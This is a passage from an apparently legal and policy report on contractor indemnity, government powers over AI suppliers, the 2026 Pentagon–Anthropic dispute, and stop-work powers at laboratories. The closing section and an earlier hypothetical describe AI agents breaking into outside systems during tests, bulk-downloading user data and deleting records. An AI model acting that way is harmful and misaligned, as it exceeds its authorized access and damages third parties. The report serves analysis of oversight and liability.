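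In 2010 an appeals court threw out the judgment. It agreed with the companies that the jury should have looked for physical damage or the loss of a particular use of the land. Contamination and lower property values were not enough to prove a nuclear incident.

This argument was risky for the companies, because the indemnity also requires a nuclear incident. The landowners stopped trying to prove one and asked for a judgment under Colorado's ordinary nuisance law. The appeals court let them do so in *Cook v. Rockwell International Corporation* (Gorsuch, 2015). Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion and suggested that the companies had won the argument over the nuclear incident but lost the larger dispute.

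In May 2016 Rockwell and Dow settled for $375 million, with Rockwell responsible for $244 million and Dow for $131 million. Both expected the government to repay them, but a department spokesman could not immediately say whether it would cover the full amount, the Associated Press (2016) reported. The department had authorized the settlement, and that December a federal board that hears contract disputes ordered the government to pay. Dow received its full share on January 17, 2017, according to *Commitments and Contingent Liabilities* in its 2016 annual report.

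The Treasury paid the entire $375 million to Dow and to Boeing, which had bought parts of Rockwell, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama Administration Paid $375M Settlement to Dow, Boeing in Its Final Week*. In 2015, a Dow spokeswoman had predicted that any judgment would have "no financial impact on Dow" (RT Specialty's *Appeals Court Backs Claim under State Law in Colorado’s Rocky Flats Case*). Rockwell's criminal fine was separate because the indemnity covers claims by the public, not criminal penalties.

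### Harm that is not nuclear

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets some agencies indemnify contractors for other unusually hazardous work, such as making rocket fuel. A senior official must find that the indemnity would help national defense, and the contract must define the hazardous risk. The government then pays, with no fixed limit, for losses from that risk that insurance does not cover.

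Under the standard clause for this indemnity, the government would still pay outsiders' claims even if the contractor's top officials had engaged in misconduct. In that case, however, it would not pay for damage to the contractor's own property, and it could pursue its own claims against the contractor.

Since 1988, the Price-Anderson Act has been the only source of indemnity for nuclear accidents under Energy Department contracts, so Public Law 85-804 matters at the laboratories mainly for other risks.

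Under the Energy Department's standard insurance clause for management and operating contracts, the department must also reimburse laboratory operators for liabilities to outsiders that insurance does not cover. Nobody has to decide beforehand that the work is unusually hazardous. But reimbursement depends on Congress having provided the money, and the department can refuse to pay if the contractor's managers caused the harm through willful misconduct, bad faith or a failure to use prudent business judgment.

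A contractor without any of these promises may have to pay alone. In the 1960s the government ordered several chemical companies to make Agent Orange, a herbicide that the military sprayed in Vietnam. The government set the formula and told the companies how to mark the drums. Veterans later sued the companies over illnesses they blamed on dioxin, a toxic byproduct in the herbicide.

In 1984, hours before the trial was to start, the manufacturers agreed to a $180 million settlement. Hercules paid about $18.8 million of it and a smaller company, Thompson, paid about $3.1 million. The two companies had also spent more than $9 million on their defense. They asked the government to repay them, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them six to two in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996).

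The companies argued that the government had guaranteed its formula. The Court replied that an agency that provides specifications promises only that a contractor can do the job by following them. Thompson also argued that the government had implicitly promised to indemnify it by forcing it to make the product. The Court thought this unlikely, because federal law forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, and an open-ended promise to pay third parties' claims would normally break that rule.

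The manufacturers might have avoided paying anything if they had gone to trial. Nearly 300 plaintiffs stayed out of the settlement and sued separately, and an appeals court ruled against all of them because the companies had been following government specifications.

### When can a contractor defeat the lawsuit?

A contractor has two main defenses based on its work for the government. The older one comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A company building dikes on the Missouri River for the government washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court ruled that the company was not liable, because the government had the power to authorize the work and the company had done only what the government authorized.

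The newer defense covers the design of equipment. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter copilot who drowned after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Court set three conditions for the manufacturer to escape liability under state law:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
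- The equipment conformed to them.
- The manufacturer warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The defense usually fails if the government buys a standard commercial product or leaves the dangerous feature to the manufacturer. In the Court's example, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only how much cooling it wants, so the manufacturer can follow both the contract and a state's safety rules.

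Two decisions in 2026 limited these defenses. In February the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *GEO Group v. Menocal* that *Yearsley* is a defense and not an immunity from being sued. If the trial judge rejects the defense, the contractor usually cannot appeal until after the trial, which makes settling more attractive even for a contractor with a good argument.

In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6–3 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* to revive a soldier's lawsuit against Fluor, a military contractor. The soldier was wounded in a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for a Fluor subcontractor, and the Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him. The lower courts had dismissed the lawsuit because it arose from wartime operations. The majority reasoned that *Boyle* protects a contractor that did what the government told it to do, whereas the soldier accused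 Fluor of violating the government's instructions.

Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that a state jury should not judge security on a base in a war zone. The military had decided to employ Afghans despite the risk, and he thought Fluor's supervision was hard to separate from that decision. This argument would be weaker for a laboratory in California or New Mexico.

### Can the victims sue the government?

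Victims can sue the government for its employees' negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the law excludes the acts of contractors. Because contractors employ most people at a GOCO site, this exclusion covers most of the people who could cause an accident. Victims might get around it by showing that federal officials supervised the contractor's detailed work day to day. Approving budgets and inspecting the site would not normally be enough.

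Under the discretionary-function exception, the government is also immune when its employees make choices that involve policy, even bad ones. A field office manager who weighs safety against production before approving an experiment is probably making such a choice. But if a regulation required the manager to check a particular alarm first, the manager had no choice about the check, and a lawsuit over missing it could go ahead.

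The family of the worker killed at Lake City faced both obstacles, and could not rely on Orbital ATK's mistakes.

### What can the contractor still lose?

An indemnified contractor can still face fines. The maximum fine for breaking the Energy Department's nuclear safety rules is now more than $200,000 per violation per day. The 1988 law exempted several operators, including the University of California and the nonprofit Battelle, so for years the department could cite some of its most important laboratories for violations but not fine them.

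In 2005, Congress ended the exemption for new contracts and instead capped a nonprofit's fines each year at its fees for that year. A nonprofit that earns $3 million in fees one year can therefore be fined at most $3 million that year, however much damage it causes.

Fines have been small compared with the cost of a serious accident. One of the largest the department has proposed was $3 million, against the University of California in 2007, after police found classified documents from Los Alamos in a subcontractor employee's home.

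Fee cuts can be much bigger. The university lost $5.8 million over the missing disks in 2004, about two-thirds of the fee it could have earned that year. After the waste drum burst in 2014, the company that then ran Los Alamos lost about $57 million of a possible $63 million in fees. But that was less than a quarter of what the Energy Department first estimated it would cost to reopen the underground plant. The department also agreed to fund about $74 million in roads and other projects to settle New Mexico's claims over the accident.

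Losing the contract is the most serious penalty. The company forfeited a contract extension after the drum accident, and a new operator replaced it in 2018. But the University of California was a partner in both companies, so the change hurt the university less than it appeared to.

### An AI accident that costs $2 billion

Suppose a laboratory contractor uses an AI system on a government-owned computer to look for weaknesses in the laboratory's own network. Because someone misconfigured the connection, the AI system reaches the internet, breaks into other companies' networks and wipes their data. The companies lose $2 billion and sue the contractor.

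The companies would first have to prove negligence. Courts have little experience deciding what reasonable care means for an AI system that acts on its own. Many states also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, and courts disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property. The companies and their insurers might therefore bear much of the $2 billion loss, whatever the laboratory's contract says.

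If the companies could overcome these problems, the rules would probably apply as follows.

| Rule | Likely result | What is untested |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | No indemnity, because the harm is not nuclear | Whether it would apply if the AI system caused a radioactive release |
| Public Law 85-804 | Indemnity only if the contract defined this risk as unusually hazardous | Whether officials would accept an AI system as unusually hazardous |
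| Standard insurance clause | Reimbursement, if Congress has provided the money and managers acted prudently | What prudence requires when nobody can fully predict the system |
| *Boyle* | Little protection, unless the department approved the feature that failed | Whether anyone can write precise enough specifications for a trained model |
| *Yearsley* | No protection, unless the department authorized the break-ins | Whether a contractor exceeds its authority when only its AI system does |
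| Federal Tort Claims Act | Most claims against the government fail | Whether officials broke a mandatory rule about AI |

The insurance clause would probably matter most. It puts the laboratory operator in a better position than Hercules, which had no written promise. But $2 billion is a large part of any laboratory's annual budget, so Congress might have to appropriate extra money. If Congress refused, the victims could have trouble collecting, because the operator is often a company set up for that one contract, with few assets of its own.

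The reason for the wrong connection would also matter. If a technician made the mistake despite good procedures, the department would have little ground for refusing to pay. If senior managers had ignored warnings to finish a test on time, the department could argue that they had not been prudent. Unlike a nuclear indemnity, this gives the contractor a reason to be careful.

The contractor defense from *Boyle* fits AI poorly. A laboratory that installs a company's commercial model is buying something close to a standard product, so the defense would probably not protect the company that built it. A model made to the department's order would be a harder case. If officials specified its training data and the tests it must pass, but not the behavior that caused the harm, a court could reasonably compare it to the air conditioner in *Boyle*.

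The victims might also sue the company that supplied the model, which may have far more money than the laboratory operator. The supplier's own contract may or may not include an indemnity from the laboratory.

If the accident happened at a private data center on leased federal land, the insurance clause would not apply, because the tenant has no operating contract. The tenant or the owner of the AI system would have to pay whatever its insurance did not cover.

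### Does indemnity make contractors careless?

Contractors argue that few capable companies would do this work without an indemnity. Brown (2021), a lawyer writing for a group of Energy Department contractors, adds that a large accident could bankrupt a contractor and leave the victims with nothing. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) recommended keeping the domestic coverage "unchanged and undiminished".

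The size of the fees supports the argument about recruiting operators. A $2 billion judgment would be more than 600 times the maximum fee for operating Jefferson Lab in 2019. No sensible company would take that risk for that fee. The government could offer higher fees instead, but taxpayers would then pay for the risk every year, even without an accident.

The opposing argument is that a company takes less care when someone else pays for its mistakes. At Rocky Flats, for example, taxpayers paid the neighbors even though Rockwell had pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. The main cost of the government's promise to pay would come from a rare and very large accident. The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, says that Price-Anderson has cost taxpayers little, but the absence of such an accident so far does not show that the promise is cheap.

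It is hard to tell how much the indemnity affected behavior at Rocky Flats. The government paid 27 years after the lawsuit began, and most of the managers responsible had probably left by then. Even if Rockwell had expected to pay, a bill that far in the future might not have changed its behavior much. A prompt fee cut, though much smaller, probably influences managers more.

The need to compensate victims is a good reason for the government to pay them, but it is not a good reason to let the contractor pay nothing. The government could pay the victims in full and then recover a limited sum from a grossly negligent contractor. The Secretary of Energy can already require contractors to carry some insurance against nuclear accidents, but the department's standard clause normally does not require it.

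The case for indemnity is weaker for a large AI company than for a nonprofit that runs a laboratory. The company may be able to pay $2 billion, and it has commercial reasons to do the work besides the contract fee. But some AI accidents could cost more than any company could pay. For those accidents, the researcher Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that the government indemnify AI developers and charge them fees based on expert estimates of the risk. A developer could lower its fee by making its systems safer. Energy Department contractors don't have that incentive because they pay no fee for their indemnity.

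The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work, and they would lose the protection if they acted recklessly. Unlike Price-Anderson, the bill would not provide government money for the people who could no longer sue.

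## Who can switch off a company's AI model that the government uses?

Who can switch off the model depends on whose computers run it. If the company runs it in its own data centers, the company can cut off a government user almost immediately. If the government has a copy of the weights on its own network, the company can't reach that copy, so only the government or the contractor that operates the network can shut it down. The contract determines whether either side may lawfully switch the model off.

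In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, fought over these questions in two courts, which reached opposite results.

### What does an ordinary defense contract allow?

A company that sells software usually keeps ownership and gives the buyer a license, which can forbid some uses. A truck manufacturer, by contrast, has no say in where the Army drives the trucks it buys. Under the Pentagon's purchasing rules, officials should generally accept a commercial program's usual license unless it conflicts with federal law or doesn't meet the users' needs. An AI company that limits how its model is used is therefore using a familiar kind of license term.

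The Pentagon published a guide in August 2025 on acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began within five months. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) concluded that the dispute exposed a "conflicted strategy" for acquiring those rights.

A supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute. The standard disputes clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires the contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" and follow the contracting officer's decision until the dispute is over. Suppose a company runs a translation program for the Air Force, and the contracting officer says the contract covers two languages that the company thinks are not included. The company has to translate them and can claim the extra cost afterward. If it switches the program off instead, the government can terminate the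 contract for default and charge the company for a replacement. A supplier may have the right to stop if the government has seriously broken the contract, for example by not paying, but it risks a judge later disagreeing.

This duty covers work the supplier has already agreed to do. It does not make the supplier accept new terms or sign another contract.

The duty to continue work during a dispute may also be weaker in AI deals. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was an "other transaction", which most federal purchasing rules do not cover, so any duty to continue depended on what the two sides wrote into the agreement. Pentagon users also reached Claude through other contractors' platforms. There, the disputes clause binds the platform's contractor, and Anthropic owes only what its agreement with that contractor requires.

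The government can leave much more easily. It can terminate for convenience, as described earlier, or simply stop using the model.

The government can also demand service from an unwilling company. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept defense orders and fill them before other customers' orders. Officials routinely use it to get military orders for parts and materials filled first. An AI company short of chips might have to serve the Pentagon before its commercial customers.

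It is unclear whether the law could also remove a company's limits on how customers use its model. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a company may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. An AI company could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and that a model retrained without safeguards is something it does not supply. The government could reply that "terms of sale" means terms such as price and delivery, and that it wants the existing model without the contractual limits. The company's argument is stronger if the government wants a retrained model than if it only wants the usage limits removed from the contract.

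### The two limits on Claude

Intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. A July 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. The Pentagon had also granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

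The Pentagon's terms of use were looser than the public's. For example, they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

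Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

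The Pentagon argued that the law already limits the military and that a supplier should not add its own limits. It also had a practical objection. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, stated that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, a commander under attack might have had to wait for the company to respond. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

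On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, while using the Act implied that the Pentagon could not do without it.

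Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The supply chain risk designation

In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

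Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. It relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers of information technology. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, called the designation unprecedented. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Civilian agencies had already begun to cut off Claude, with the Treasury, the State Department and others doing so within days. NNSA told its teams to pause NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's AI, and issued stop-work orders to the company.

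Hegseth also said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. The Pentagon had good reason to avoid a sudden gap in service during military operations, but a plan to run Claude for six more months is hard to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic might sabotage it at any moment.

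### Could Anthropic have disabled Claude?

The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its "redlines". He said the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Anthropic answered with sworn statements from two of its executives. The company gives a finished model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. The deployed copy does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type into it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores the risk of each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud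 providers test before the Pentagon approves it.

The government offered no evidence against this account, and its argument changed. On March 17 Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. A week later, he dropped that claim in his second statement and discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update.

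The Pentagon can protect itself from a bad update by keeping the version it has already tested. Anthropic's remaining leverage is that it can decline to provide the next model. A refusal could become a serious problem for the Pentagon within a year or so, as newer models overtake the old one, but it could not stop an operation already under way.

The training already in the weights is a better reason for concern. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some requests, and a copied model declines them wherever it runs. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude would not answer some of their prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The prompts had failed without anyone at the company intervening, so a supplier with no remote access can still influence what a deployed model will do.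 Testing before installation should find many of these refusals, though testers cannot try every request a soldier might make.

### The California ruling

Because the Pentagon had used two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 against the President's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under one of the laws. The injunction took effect on April 2, according to the law firm Jones Walker. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent the Pentagon from switching suppliers.

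On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because the company was becoming more hostile in the press. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin thought he would hardly have written this if he believed the company might sabotage the military.

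She also found that the government should have let Anthropic respond before it acted. The company could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to deployed models, and the government had not shown that an emergency justified skipping this step.

Judge Lin said the designation itself broke the law in several ways. She was applying Section 3252 of Title 10, which deals with an "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a national security system. She read it as aimed at hidden attacks, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Hegseth had to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but his letters did not discuss any.

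The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning military suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost only its claim that the President had exceeded his powers and its claims against agencies that had taken no final action. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company by ordinary lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The other law, Section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under it. On April 8, a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's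 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3, and Anthropic challenged that decision too (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

On September 25, 2026, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 192 F.4th 537. Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon was also unsure whether the model would work when needed because of a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation overseas.

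This dispute over the operation is weaker evidence than it appears. According to the California ruling, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude when talking to another supplier. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use.

The majority's reasoning did not depend on Anthropic being able to switch the model off. At the hearing in May, Katsas had raised the model's unpredictability, saying "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A model that refuses a request in the field is a problem for the military whether or not anyone at the company is monitoring it.

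Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, even without a bad motive. On this reading, the risk depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

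Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding from the law's wording and history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a certain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

Her objection is strong because many software companies limit what customers may do with their products, and the majority's reading could cover an ordinary license. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also faulted the majority for relying on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

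The best argument for the government's position comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the think tank argued that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology can create a danger without intending sabotage. That is true, and a commander would care more about whether the model works than about why it doesn't. But the argument is a clearer reason to buy from another supplier than to apply a law about sabotage.

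### How could the two courts disagree?

| Question | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| Who can be a risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage or "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| Does it require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
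| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the notice adequate? | No, it should have come first | Yes, it came promptly, with a fair chance to respond |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. Section 4713 refers to "any person", while the other law refers to an "adversary", a term that is harder to apply to an American company. Section 4713 also uses "manipulate", which is broader than the other law's "subvert". A judge could reasonably decide that Anthropic met one definition and not the other. Section 4713 also expressly lets an agency delay notice when national security is urgent.

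The two courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed the designation, the President's order, and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. Much of her evidence that the government wanted revenge was the breadth of the order and the ban, and the insults in them. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only a decision about the Pentagon's own supply chain.

But neither of these differences fully explains the First Amendment rulings. Both courts were judging actions Hegseth took against Anthropic in the same week, but they disagreed about his motive and about how far to trust officials who say they are protecting national security. Lin concluded that Anthropic's refusal would not have led to these measures without its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the refusal was the reason.

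The D.C. Circuit's decision does not overturn Lin's preliminary injunction, because her court is in a different circuit. The government had appealed the injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. In the meantime, the Pentagon can use Section 4713 to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. It cannot use that power to restrict a contractor's unrelated business with Anthropic.

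On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. But three cases are a small sample, and the full court rarely rehears cases.

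The Pentagon can stop using Claude whatever the full court decides. Even Lin considered the Pentagon "undisputedly free" to choose its AI supplier. The remaining dispute is over whether it can also label the supplier a security risk and make its other contractors remove the model from their military work.

### How does OpenAI's agreement differ?

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order against Anthropic. It published excerpts from the contract and an explanation in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

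The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had resisted. Under the contract, the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and intelligence work must comply with existing privacy law. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI announced further language that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

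OpenAI also kept some technical control. The models run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon does not install them on devices such as drones. OpenAI runs the safety layer, the programs around the model that can check requests and answers, and says it decides what goes into that layer. It also keeps engineers and safety researchers with security clearances involved in the work, and they could see problems that most of their colleagues are not cleared to know about.

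| Feature | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Broad, with two uses forbidden | All lawful purposes, with limits mostly tied to law and Pentagon policy |
| Who runs the model | The Pentagon or its contractors | OpenAI, in the cloud |
| Safety layer | A monitor that cannot block requests | Run by OpenAI |
| Company staff | Cannot see users' prompts | Cleared staff stay involved |
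| Company's means of intervening | None after deployment | Changing the safety layer or ending the service |

OpenAI therefore seems to have more technical power to interrupt the Pentagon's work than Anthropic had. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a supplier could disable a model during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more. The Pentagon may have cared more about whether a supplier would want to intervene, and a company that has accepted all lawful uses has less reason to. But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could still apply to OpenAI if its safety layer ever blocked a lawful military request, because the majority did not require a bad motive.

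OpenAI has said it could end its contract with the Pentagon if the government broke the terms. But the two might disagree about whether a particular use was lawful, and the published excerpts of the contract do not settle who would win that dispute. The Pentagon has far more experience arguing that its operations are legal. If the contract contains the standard disputes clause, OpenAI might also have to keep the service running during the dispute.

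Amodei told his staff in an internal memo that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken a deal that Anthropic had lost, so his opinion is weak evidence on its own. Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless filed court briefs, in their personal capacities, supporting Anthropic.

### Can the government withdraw a model it does not own?

The government can also stop a company from offering a model to anyone. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on July 1.

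Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreigners inside the United States. Such a rule still allows sales to Americans, but a company that serves a model online may not be able to quickly separate them from its foreign customers and employees. Withdrawing the model from everyone may then be the only safe way to comply.

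This power works best against a model that runs in the company's own data centers, because the company can switch off the service for all its customers at once. It would do little about copies that other people already hold. The power does not depend on a contract, so the government can also use it against a company that sells the government nothing.

OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A request has no legal force by itself, but OpenAI had an obvious reason to agree because a competitor had just lost its two best products for almost three weeks.

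Officially, testing before release is voluntary. An executive order in June 2026 called for a framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice.

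The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies, because a developer that skips the voluntary test now knows that the government has another way to keep its model off the market. Still, one forced withdrawal and one limited release are not much evidence of a regular system, and no law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The word "licensing" may also suggest a more orderly process than exists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its requirements for licensing a reactor, and an applicant can contest a refusal. But The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework for AI models.

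The secrecy makes it hard to know what a company has to do to get a model back on sale. A stop-work order at least has a time limit, and the contractor can ask for its extra costs. But a company that withdraws a commercial model under export controls has no contract that entitles it to compensation.

Courts also offer less protection against export controls, because the law behind them exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which Anthropic used in California to challenge the Pentagon's designation. A company could still claim that officials had violated its constitutional rights, but it would be hard to win a lawsuit in 19 days.

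## Would these powers work on an AI training run?

The laboratory safety rules clearly apply when water drips onto live copper bars, and cutting the power ends the danger. But an AI model can be dangerous even when its computer is working properly. In that case, the laboratory powers to stop work would help only if their legal conditions covered the harm and stopping the computer prevented it.

### Do the safety rules cover AI harms?

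The fastest powers to stop work at an Energy Department laboratory mostly depend on danger to health, safety or the environment. The table applies them to three things that could go wrong with a model there. An AI agent is a system that takes actions by itself, such as running programs or logging in to other computers.

| Event | Worker's right to stop work | Federal safety order | Stop-work order |
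|---|---|---|---|
| A test shows that the model has a dangerous capability | No | Probably not, unless the contractor broke a safety requirement | Yes |
| Someone steals the weights | No | Probably not | Yes, but the thief keeps the copy |
| An AI agent enters outside systems during a test | Only if it endangers employees | Only if it endangers health, safety or the environment | Yes, if officials find out in time |

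The laboratory director could shut down the computer in every case.

Suppose a test shows that a half-trained model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. An engineer could not use the worker safety rule, because nobody in the building is in danger. The contracting officer would have trouble using the safety clause, because a capability that nobody has used is not yet substantial harm and probably not imminent danger. The argument for imminent danger would be much stronger if the contractor planned to put the model on the public internet the next morning.

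Hastings-Woodhouse sees a similar gap in the whistleblower law's requirement of a "substantial and specific danger". Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is and when it might happen, so an employee might not be able to show the danger is specific. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

The safety clause was not written for security breaches such as the theft of model weights. The director could disconnect the computer immediately, which would help if the thief was still copying. Once the copying was finished, stopping the training run would protect only later versions of the model. The laboratory might not notice the theft, because copying leaves the original weights in place, whereas a stolen plutonium part would be missing from the inventory.

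AI agents have already entered outside systems during tests, though not at a government laboratory. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open. In one incident, a model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

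If a laboratory contractor's agent did this, the safety clause would probably not apply, because losing data doesn't usually endanger anyone's health. It might apply if the agent got into a hospital's network. Otherwise the contracting officer would need a superior's approval for a stop-work order while the agent kept working. Anthropic's test runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so an order could conceivably have arrived in time if anyone had known about the problem.

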